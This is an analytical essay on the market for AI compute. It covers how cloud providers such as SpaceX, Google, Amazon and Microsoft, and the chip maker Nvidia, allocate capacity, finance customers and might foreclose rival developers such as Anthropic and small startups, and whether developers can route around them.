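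Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged the deal and extended the period during which neither can cancel. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, neither side can cancel one agreement until January 2027 or another until March 2027. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore start losing capacity in April 2027 and lose all of it by the end of June.

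A supplier that can withdraw this much compute in three months has an obvious opportunity for hold-up. Anthropic's replacement capacity may not arrive in time. As of the 2 November amendment, $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in total commitments either depends on unmet conditions, such as a supplier's financing, or can still be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that $213.8 billion after September 2027.

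Cloud providers can also depend on the developers who rent from them. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified it as Anthropic. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find other tenants for a large amount of capacity. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic will drop the SpaceX capacity first, since it is expensive and easy to cancel.

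An unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, which circulated in November, indicated that the lease would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Reportedly, neither side had given notice. Each company has reason to seem unconcerned about losing the other, so Musk's remark is weak evidence of what SpaceX would do.

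SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1 because it had trouble using it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of latency (the time signals take to travel) between the site and SpaceX's other data centres, and of a mismatch between their chips. Renting was the better choice because the chips might otherwise have stood idle or performed poorly, and because Grok would probably have won only a small share of any customers Claude lost.

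#### Meta's refusal

Meta, by contrast, debated a request for capacity from Anthropic and decided against it "for now", after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang. The account comes from unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

Meta's refusal to rent chips to Anthropic, a rival, is consistent with foreclosure but doesn't prove it. Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025 and had its own uses for the chips. If it needed all of them, it had a reason to refuse everyone. To show foreclosure, one would need to know whether Meta would have rented the same chips to a customer that didn't compete with it.

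#### The case for the providers

Amazon and Google have a lot to lose if Anthropic does badly. Each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Alphabet and Microsoft also bought shares in a private placement alongside the offering. Bloomberg calculates Amazon's economic stake at about 9%, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In the worked example, refusing would cost Amazon $0.27 per GPU-hour through its 9% stake, much less than the $0.96 it would gain.

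The cloud providers also earn fees on Anthropic's sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through the three clouds, which bill the customers and keep a share. Reuters estimated that share at 16 cents per dollar in 2025, but it may have risen a lot since. Anthropic's fees to channel partners, a group that includes the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If the clouds received nearly all of that increase, it comes to about 35 cents for each dollar of revenue Anthropic made through them.

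Suppose each cloud handles a third of these sales, or 16% of the rival's total. If the rival lost $8 of revenue, the provider would lose between $0.20 and $0.45 in fees. Including the effect of a 9% stake, refusing would cost the provider between $0.47 and $0.72. The $0.96 gain is still larger, but it would fall below the cost if the provider captured less than about 10% to 15% of the rival's lost sales.

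Nobody outside these companies knows that share. It is probably higher for Google, whose Gemini models compete directly with Claude, than for Amazon, whose own models are less prominent. The $8 is also a guess. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, or about $4 per GPU-hour if rent is $2 an hour. If we count only the compute that serves customers, the figure for the first half of the year would be about $14. We can use the condition to see which facts matter, but not to tell whether a particular provider has an incentive to refuse.

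The providers have sold Anthropic a great deal of compute. Reported figures for Anthropic's commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion in September to $121.3 billion in November, though the reports may not count the same contracts. A company trying to deprive a rival of compute would be unlikely to agree to supply it until 2033.

Google also seems to be short of compute itself. It pays SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity, with the right to leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, and Musk says Google wants more, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer in 2024, but less than two years later he told one of his teams that it had lost part of its compute allocation to another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Since Google rations compute even for one of its most expensive employees,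 giving an outside customer less than it asks for is weak evidence that Google plans to harm that customer.

All this makes a complete cut-off by Amazon or Google unlikely. A provider could still deliver a rival's capacity later than its own, or charge more for chips outside the long contracts. Neither would show up in the prospectus figures.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI got money and very large clusters when few companies would have built them for a small research organisation. In exchange, it gave up the option of using other cloud providers when Microsoft could not or would not supply as much as it wanted.

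The arrangement loosened as OpenAI's needs grew. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, which let it match a competing offer before OpenAI could accept it. In October 2025 it gave up that right too. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft held a stake of about 27% in OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed with many other suppliers.

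In the worked example, a 27% stake is close to the threshold, because refusing OpenAI would cost Microsoft $0.81 per GPU-hour and gain it $0.96. A provider with a stake that size has much less reason to harm its tenant than one with none. Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, so it benefited from OpenAI's success apart from its stake.

Gaining the right to leave did not quickly change where OpenAI's money went. About 81% of its cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, which relies on financial statements that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. That figure may include payments other than rent, such as Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. New data centres take years to build, so a developer that is free to switch providers still has to wait for capacity elsewhere.

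#### How Microsoft divides its new chips

Microsoft has been unusually open about favouring its own products. On its January 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said the company allocates new GPUs first to the growth of its own applications, such as the Copilot assistants, then to its research teams, and gives Azure customers what remains. Azure's revenue grew 39% that quarter, and Hood said growth would have been above 40% if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that arrived in the previous two quarters.

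So Microsoft was choosing to give up some rental income, for good commercial reasons. An application can earn more from a chip than renting the chip out would, and it can keep customers for years. Hood did not describe anything that singled out developers that compete with Microsoft. But Microsoft's own products got capacity before developers renting from Azure did.

#### The FTC staff study

In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US competition authorities, published a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff had access to internal documents and contract terms because the agency had ordered the five companies to provide them.

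The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity and rights to a share of revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to be the developer's exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud, and in return they got access to compute, sometimes at a discount. For example, the Indian Express reports that Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of it on the two companies' cloud services.

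The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineering talent, raise the cost of switching providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers. They did not conclude that any of the contracts broke the law.

A cloud provider that wants to charge a rival as much as it can bear needs to know how much profit the rival makes from a chip, which is p in the condition. A company renting out chips normally has to guess, but one that hosts a developer's training runs and sells the developer's models can make a much better estimate. Anthropic's prospectus, published nearly two years after the study, still warns that the clouds have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

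### What small developers have to sign

Small developers have far less bargaining power than Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the largest customers any cloud provider has. Early in the AI boom, small developers could rent a cluster from Amazon without a multi-year commitment or a large upfront payment. As the frontier developers took up the available capacity, providers began to require multi-year contracts, with upfront payments often as high as 30%, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Some providers also ask a startup to find a guarantor who will pay if it can't.

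Rents have risen at the same time. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. Epoch AI found a rise of about 30% for the year to May 2026, so either rents rose faster later in the year or the two firms track different contracts.

For a small developer, the length of the contract can matter more than the hourly price. In 2025 a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract. At an illustrative $3 an hour per GPU, the two months would cost about $530,000, while a three-year contract for the same GPUs would cost about $9.5 million. With 30% due upfront, the startup would have to pay $2.8 million before the run began, more than five times the cost of the run. It would then have to find a use for the chips for the other 34 months or resell them.

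Y Combinator responded by setting up a cluster for its own startups, which opened in July. Other investors reserve chips and rent them to the companies they back, or guarantee those companies' contracts. This helps founders who have a well-connected investor. Some founders without one turn to providers with poor security or unreliable equipment. Developers may not get chips even after signing a contract. The open-source developer Arcee lost a deal for money and compute when its partner's data centre was delayed.

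Foreclosure isn't needed to explain why providers demand long contracts and upfront payments. A provider that refuses to serve one small startup wins almost none of that startup's sales, so it gains almost nothing by refusing. It does have reason to worry about being paid, because it buys chips that lose value quickly, often with borrowed money, and a startup may fail within a year. Long contracts and upfront payments move that risk to the customer, and a neocloud can show the contracts to its lenders.

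Because capacity is hard to get, some companies sign for more than they need, which worsens the shortage. Startups whose products sell less than expected have to resell what is left over, which suits the providers because they have already been paid. Developers have to guess years in advance how much compute they will need, and a large error in either direction can ruin them. They may go bankrupt paying for chips they don't use, or be unable to serve their customers.

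## How chip makers influence who gets chips

A cloud provider that turns customers away is often waiting for chips itself, because chip makers can't supply everyone. Chip makers could raise prices until demand fell to match supply. They can also influence who gets chips through the order in which they supply customers, the finance they offer to buyers, and the conditions they set on reselling or renting out the chips. Most of the public evidence is about Nvidia, by far the largest seller.

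### The order of supply

In an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, explained how the company allocates its chips. Nvidia looks at customers' forecasts and purchase orders, checks whether their data centres are ready, then supplies them in the order they placed their orders, according to SemiWiki (2026). Huang denied that Nvidia charges more when demand rises. "That's just never been a practice of ours," he said, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder* (2026).

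Nvidia has a commercial reason to look fair when it allocates chips, because a customer that suspects favouritism may order more than it needs or turn to AMD (Fortune, 2024). Later that year, when Huang spoke about the strain of allocating chips, Fortune (2024) wrote that customers see each chip they get as an advantage over rivals who got none.

Nvidia's latest results give Huang's claim about prices some support. Colette Kress, the finance chief and now interim chief executive, said in November that Nvidia had absorbed higher costs to honour existing orders at the agreed prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. It plans new prices for its next fiscal year to recover some of the cost.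 The promise thus protects customers who have already ordered, but gives little indication of what new customers will pay.

Checking whether a data centre is ready can change the order of delivery a lot. Suppose company A orders 50,000 GPUs in January for a building that opens in December, and company B orders the same number in April for a building that opens in June. If Nvidia has 50,000 GPUs to ship in June, strict order of purchase would send them to A, which would store them for six months. Under Huang's rule, they would go to B. This gets more use out of scarce chips, but it favours companies that already have buildings and electricity, which take longer to arrange than chips. Huang repeated the point in October, when the analyst Nick Patience heard him say that if a site is delayed, the compute goes somewhere else.

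Large customers may also be able to order earlier. In February 2024 Huang said that the big cloud companies, which then made up 40% of Nvidia's data-centre business, knew its product plans, the timing, the quantities and their allocation. He offered this as evidence of fair dealing, but a startup without the same information would find it harder to order in time. The whole account of the queue comes from Nvidia, and outsiders can't check it.

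Nvidia also affects how many chips its competitors can make. By late October 2026 it had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and it attributed the latest rise mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Other designers can't use the memory that Nvidia has reserved. Patel suggested to Huang that these commitments were Nvidia's main protection against rivals, and Huang agreed that they were "hard for someone else to do". The commitments may also increase the total supply. Huang has argued that a memory maker can "take that to the bank" when Nvidia promises to use a new plant, according to PC Gamer.

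### How the AI Compute Partnership works

A queue treats buyers equally only once they have placed an order, and many smaller companies can't borrow enough to place one. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) explain in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that lenders want a long contract with a creditworthy tenant, usually a hyperscaler that commits for five years. A neocloud needs money for deposits before it can win such a tenant, but investors want to see the tenant and the lenders first, and so do data-centre owners. A neocloud that hopes to rent to startups for a few months at a time therefore struggles to borrow.

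In July 2026, Nvidia announced a programme that Mint's version of a Wall Street Journal article calls the AI Compute Partnership. According to Nvidia, its first partners were Sharon AI, which is installing up to 40,000 GPUs, and Firmus, which is building a campus in Indonesia for up to 170,000.

1. A neocloud buys Nvidia's chips and finds a data centre for them.
2. Nvidia promises to rent the capacity itself, typically for six years and at rates agreed in advance, if the neocloud can't find other customers. This is a take-or-pay commitment, and the agreed rate is a floor under the neocloud's income.
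3. The neocloud shows the promise to lenders, who rely on Nvidia's credit rating instead of the neocloud's.
4. The neocloud rents the chips to customers. It can stop supplying Nvidia and sell to someone else at a better rate, according to the quarterly filing in which Nvidia (2026) described the agreements.
5. If customers pay more than the agreed rate, Nvidia takes part of the excess. The Journal's unnamed sources put its share at 50%.

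For example, a floor of $2 per GPU-hour would guarantee a neocloud with 10,000 GPUs $175 million over the 8,760 hours in a year. If electricity, space and staff cost $45 million, $130 million is left for lenders. Banks want that cash to be at least 1.3 times the debt payments, according to Nishball and colleagues, so the neocloud can afford payments of $100 million a year. At 6% interest over six years, those payments support a loan of about $490 million. Lenders can offer a rate near 6% because they are relying on a financially strong company. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, while its ordinary bonds yield about 10%.

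The next table shows what Nvidia and the neocloud would get in a year if Nvidia took half of any rent above $2 and the two companies settled up separately for each GPU.

| What happens | Customers pay | Nvidia | Neocloud ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers rent every GPU at $3 | $263 million | Receives $44 million | $219 million |
| Customers rent every GPU at $2 | $175 million | Receives nothing | $175 million |
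| Customers rent half the GPUs at $3 | $131 million | Receives $22 million, pays $88 million | $197 million |
| Nobody rents | $0 | Pays $175 million | $175 million |

If the cluster were always either full at $3 or empty, the floor would pay for itself only if the cluster was full at least four years in five. But Nvidia could use the empty GPUs for its own research, and it also profits from selling the chips. At an illustrative price of $40,000 each and a gross margin of 75%, its gross profit on the sale is about $300 million, enough to cover a year and eight months of floor payments.

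The neocloud gives up a large part of its return in exchange for Nvidia's price floor. Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis model a newer GPU that rents for $6.75 an hour in the first year, with a floor of $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the rent above the floor, leaving the neocloud $5.52. In their model, the neocloud's owners would earn 25.4% a year on the project, compared with 40.7% without Nvidia's share, but they argue that nobody would have financed the cluster without the floor. If Nvidia had to rent all the capacity itself, the owners' return would be around zero or slightly negative, so the neocloud still has a reason to look for customers. SemiAnalysis sells advice to lenders considering these loans, which gives it a stake in the market it describes.

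At the end of July, Nvidia had $36 billion of these commitments, with no more than $8 billion due in any fiscal year up to 2031, compared with operating income of $63.7 billion in one quarter. Nishball and colleagues use an average floor of $2.36 per GPU-hour, which they consider low. At that rate, $36 billion would pay for about 290,000 GPUs for six years. That is a substantial amount of compute, but at about 2.5 H100e per GPU, it is less than CoreWeave alone owned at the end of 2025.

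### Conditions on who can rent

In late August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some providers they could rent the chips only to approved customers. Nvidia also preferred that they divide the capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than lease it to one large one. Some providers objected that they should choose their own customers. Nvidia then paused some of the deals, less than two months after announcing the programme. The Journal could not establish why, but some Nvidia employees had told customers that the programme could attract antitrust scrutiny. The Journal's account relies on unnamed sources.

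Nvidia replied that the business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". This doesn't rule out a pause in particular deals or address the reported approval rule, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treats it as a denial. Nishball and colleagues had written in July that neoclouds were free to rent to anyone. Nvidia may have offered different terms to different companies, or added the rule during negotiations.

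The programme was still running in the autumn. Nvidia reported $32 billion of these agreements in its November results, $4 billion less than in July. The drop doesn't necessarily mean Nvidia cancelled any, because its commitment also shrinks as neoclouds find other customers.

Sharon AI has signed a five-year, $1.32 billion contract with a single AI laboratory, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). This could still fit the reported preference for several small tenants, because the contract would leave most of Sharon AI's GPUs for other customers. Its $264 million a year would rent only about 7,500 of the 62,000 GPUs Sharon AI expects to install, at about $4 per GPU-hour, the rate Nishball and colleagues give for six-year contracts.

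If the Journal's account is right, the restrictions may have widened access to compute. Ten thousand current-generation GPUs equal about 25,000 H100e, which would have added only 1.4% to OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Divided among twenty startups, the same GPUs would give each one 500, and the startup in the previous section that couldn't find a suitable contract needed only 120. On its own, a neocloud might well choose one large tenant to avoid the trouble of finding and billing twenty small ones, some of which will fail. The floor lets it accept small tenants because its loan no longer depends on their credit, and Nvidia's preference would push it to do so.

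The restrictions would also give Nvidia power over which developers can rent. A startup that one neocloud turns away can normally ask another. If several neoclouds needed Nvidia's approval for their tenants, a refusal would shut a startup out of all of them, and the startup might never learn why. Startups that depend on Nvidia's approval might also hesitate to use a competitor's chips.

Nvidia's interests currently favour small developers. Hyperscalers design their own AI chips and startups generally don't, so a market with many small buyers suits Nvidia. Kress expects customers other than hyperscalers to provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre business, according to Fortune (2026). They provided 44% in the quarter to October. If Nvidia later gained more by favouring a large developer, the same approval rule would let it do so. For now the programme is too small to shut a developer out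 of the market, because most compute is outside it.

### Guarantees and stakes

Nvidia had already given CoreWeave similar support. According to Converge Digest (2025), it agreed in September 2025 to a $6.3 billion order that commits it, until April 2032, to buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell. It also owns shares in CoreWeave. For other neoclouds, Nvidia guarantees data centre rent, up to a total of $3.5 billion as of July 2026.

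Nvidia's largest guarantee is for OpenAI, which is to lease nine buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment for 20 years at SB Energy's campus in Ohio. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover certain lease and power payments, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI defaults. The guarantee takes effect for each building only when it is finished, and the first is due in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure rises as more buildings open and falls as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

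In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts there.

The Journal reported, without giving the original size, that Nvidia had scaled back an earlier version of the guarantee because it worried about investors' reaction. The cap was still $105 billion in November. Nvidia's maximum exposure from all guarantees rose from $108.5 billion in August to $118 billion, so the increase came from other agreements. Nvidia had not yet had to pay anything on any of its guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026).

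Nvidia's investments in other companies were worth $109.7 billion on 25 October, including $65.5 billion mostly in private companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). In July it had promised to invest another $25 billion, partly in AI developers. Its most ambitious plan was a $100 billion partnership with OpenAI connected to 10 gigawatts of Nvidia-based capacity, but Zuhair's *NVIDIA Says There's No Guarantee OpenAI Will Proceed* reported Nvidia's warning that the two might never reach a final agreement. Nvidia thus owns parts of some companies that compete with its other customers for chips. Huang's rule doesn't allow Nvidia to serve those companies first, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

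### Do circular deals steer the market?

Critics call deals like these circular because money from Nvidia helps a customer pay for Nvidia's chips, and they fear the deals make demand look stronger than it is. The venture investor Tom Tunguz points out that Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew 13% in the quarter to July, while sales to other data-centre customers grew 25%, and that many of those other customers needed financing. Over the same period, the average time Nvidia's customers took to pay rose from 45 to 60 days.

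The deals can also steer the market without inflating it. Nvidia's support makes some companies creditworthy, while others have to borrow on their own credit. In Ohio, that support also determines whose chips can go in OpenAI's buildings. Even if every borrower repaid its loan and Nvidia lost nothing, Nvidia would have influenced which neoclouds grew and which chips they bought.

Nvidia argues in its defence that banks would not have financed these customers, and Nishball and colleagues support this in detail. Kress argues that the company's "risk is limited", partly because other customers could use the chips if one partner's plans changed, according to Fortune (2026). In the April interview, Huang said the investments were meant to help the whole industry and not to pick winners, according to Web Directions' *Jensen Huang*. Nvidia has also announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock and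 four other financial firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion in outside money for AI infrastructure.

How much Nvidia's financing widens access depends on whether money or chips are scarce. Nishball and colleagues argued in July that money was becoming the main obstacle to building clusters for smaller customers. If so, Nvidia's support would produce clusters that nobody would otherwise have built. But Kress said in November that demand for Nvidia's products still exceeded supply. In that case, selling chips to a neocloud with Nvidia's backing makes another customer wait, and the financing mostly changes who gets chips. It may still add to supply later, if the extra orders persuade Nvidia to reserve more factory capacity.

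The shortage also weakens the accusation that Nvidia is creating false demand, since it could sell the chips anyway. That might no longer be true if the shortage ended. Rents would fall and neoclouds would ask Nvidia to pay the floors, just as its chip sales were slowing and its stakes were losing value. Kress's point about reusing the chips is strong when a single partner fails but much weaker in a general slump, when many neoclouds would be looking for new tenants at the same time.

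The OpenAI guarantee could affect the market for longer than the neocloud floors. The floors typically last six years, while OpenAI will lease the 4.25 gigawatts covered by the guarantee for 20. That capacity is more than twice the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI can still use other companies' chips elsewhere, as it plans to do with the AMD capacity it is renting from TensorWave.

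## Whether developers can get round the suppliers

Chip makers and cloud companies can steer capacity towards some developers and away from others, but this matters only if a developer that loses out has nowhere else to go. The argument that suppliers influence who builds frontier AI has four premises:

1. Frontier models need compute on a scale that few organisations can own.
2. A few companies hold the supply.
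3. Those companies can choose between customers.
4. A developer they refuse cannot replace the compute, or do without it, in time.

Therefore, suppliers influence who develops frontier AI.

Premise 2 rests on figures showing that five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. Premise 3 is true during a shortage, when suppliers have more willing buyers than chips. The other two premises are easier to doubt, because some developers have trained good models with few chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed contracts with many suppliers at once.

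The conclusion is about influence, which is weaker than control, so it would be true even if a supplier's refusal only delayed a developer by a year or forced it to pay much more.

### Training a good model with few chips

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, an open-weight language model that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.6 million. At the end of that year OpenAI had roughly 190 times as many chips, measured in H100 equivalents.

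DeepSeek saved compute in several ways. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, a short piece of text. A routing step sends the token to a few groups of parameters and skips the rest, so the chips do far fewer multiplications. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and scheduled the traffic between chips to reduce delays from the slow connections.

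The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek wrote in the same report, earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions for the Chinese market. If that estimate is roughly right, the 2,048 GPUs used for the V3 run were about 4% of DeepSeek's chips. A newcomer with only that many GPUs could have paid for the run, but probably couldn't have done the experiments that made it cheap.

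Frontier developers spend far more, though their published figures cover different things. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is about a thousand times the cost of the V3 run, but it includes experiments, failed attempts and several models. The real gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek is surely much smaller, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

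Other open-weight models also follow the frontier fairly closely. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (Cottier et al., 2024) put their lag behind the best closed models at about a year. In October 2025 the same institute, Epoch AI, used an index combining many benchmarks and put the average lag at around three months. In May 2026 it described open-weight models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality", but this was a passing remark, not a measurement.

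Compute can matter a lot even if open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models. Some open-weight models come from companies with huge fleets of chips, such as Meta, so the open-weight lag understates how far developers with little compute are behind. Followers may also learn from the leaders. OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. To the extent that this happens, followers need less compute because they build on models that other developers used a lot of compute to train.

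### Why efficiency also helps the largest owners

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They attribute the fall to GPUs, which doubled in computing power per dollar about every two years, and to better algorithms, which halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months. Together these cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which would take $1,000 to about $6 in four years.

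They write the relationship as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into arithmetic operations, f_a converts the operations into performance, and p is the model's performance. As both functions improve over time, a given p costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given i also buys a higher p, including for the largest spenders (the performance effect).

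Suppose a newcomer spends $10 million on training and a large developer spends $1 billion (illustrative figures), and efficiency then improves tenfold. The newcomer can now train a model that used to cost $100 million. The large developer can train one that would have cost $10 billion, which nobody had built before. Its effective compute is still 100 times the newcomer's. If it also quadruples its spending, as large developers have tended to do, and the newcomer's spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 400.

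Pilz and colleagues add some qualifications. Followers catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Handwritten-digit classifiers, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. Where models compete directly, as in trading or litigation, even a small lead may win most of the reward. Large developers can also keep their algorithmic improvements secret, which widens the gap. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so its larger rivals could use them too.

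The formula covers only training, not the chips a developer needs to serve its customers. It also assumes that compute gets steadily cheaper. H100 rents rose in 2026, by 30% to 60% in a year depending on the source. In November SpaceX was reportedly asking about $5 an hour for H200s, which have the H100's peak speed and more memory. At that price, V3's GPU-hours would cost about $14 million. Better algorithms may well have outweighed the rise, but for anyone renting these chips, the hardware part of the efficiency gain had reversed.

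Premise 1 is therefore too broad. A developer with modest compute can match what frontier models could do some months or a year earlier, but it is unlikely to reach a new level first. Being first brings customers and income. Pilz and colleagues also expect dangerous capabilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, to appear first in the models of the largest spenders.

### Anthropic's suppliers

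As far as the public record shows, Anthropic has done more than any other developer to avoid relying on one supplier. Two unnamed people told reporters that it expected more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, up from an estimated 1.4 at the end of 2025, and aimed to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express. The table lists its largest commitments, which The Indian Express and Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported from the prospectus.

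| Supplier | Commitment | What Anthropic gets | Has AI models that compete with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Leased equipment, mainly TPUs | No |
| Google | $121.3 billion | Cloud capacity | Yes |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia GPUs | Yes |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Cloud capacity | Yes |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Cloud capacity | Yes |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Neocloud capacity | No |
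| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Neocloud capacity | No |

Anthropic also has a $50 billion deal with the neocloud Fluidstack and an agreement with AMD that it expected in September to exceed $20 billion.

The largest of these commitments is under a fifth of the $895.4 billion total, so Anthropic could lose any one supplier and keep most of its planned capacity. But the four suppliers with competing models account for about $397 billion. The suppliers are also less varied than they look, because Anthropic's rival Google designs TPUs with Broadcom, and up to $282 billion depends on that chip family. The $895.4 billion total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

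The SpaceX deal is the best evidence of how quickly a developer can replace a supplier. Between May and December 2026, Anthropic's payments under the lease go from nothing to about $3.1 billion a month, more than its commitment to Google, which averages about $1.4 billion a month over the life of the contract. The increase in computing capacity is proportionally smaller, because short-term capacity costs significantly more.

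It also needed some luck, because SpaceX had a large working cluster that it was apparently struggling to use, and few companies are in that position. Premise 4 is false if it means that a rich developer can't replace one supplier within a year. Nobody has tested what would happen if several suppliers refused the same developer at once.

### Moving work between chips

Anthropic runs Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs as "a single, fungible pool", with software that sends each job to the chips that suit it best. According to Mint, Anthropic wrote in its filing that this "took years and significant investment to build". Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, expects this flexibility to weaken Nvidia's pricing power, because a customer that can move work between four kinds of chip has more leverage.

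He also says switching is still difficult, especially for training. Engineers have tuned most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. To use another chip well, they have to rewrite the code that does the heaviest arithmetic, divide the model differently to suit the chip's memory and connections, and check that the results still match.

Using chips from several suppliers is easier for inference than for training, because a developer can send each customer's request to whichever chip is free. A training run is a single job, so an error in new code can waste weeks of work.

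Supporting another chip costs about the same whatever the size of the developer. A hypothetical team costing $50 million a year would add little more than 0.1% to Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter 2026 pace, but would double the bill for a startup that spends $50 million a year on compute. Moorhead thinks only the biggest AI companies have the resources to switch, and Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson makes a similar point about smaller companies.

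Anthropic also still needs Nvidia. The market-research firm IDC (2026) pointed out in May that Anthropic's largest new capacity agreement, with SpaceX, centred on Nvidia GPUs, even though Anthropic's main cloud suppliers make their own chips. By the autumn, Anthropic's Broadcom leases were larger than its SpaceX commitment, so IDC's point is now somewhat weaker.

### Buying chips and building data centres

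A developer can bypass the cloud companies by getting its own chips. Anthropic leases chips and puts them in dedicated data centres under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, while partners provide the land, power and operations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. It is also buying chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and is buying cooling systems so that operators can install them faster.

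Construction is harder to speed up. The Indian Express reports that TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner, had to compete for electricians with the builders of a football stadium while it worked on an Anthropic site in New York State. Anthropic began considering smaller sites than it originally wanted, first of 200 megawatts and later of as little as 50 megawatts. Smaller sites are quicker to find, but a training run that needs one very large cluster can't easily use several small ones.

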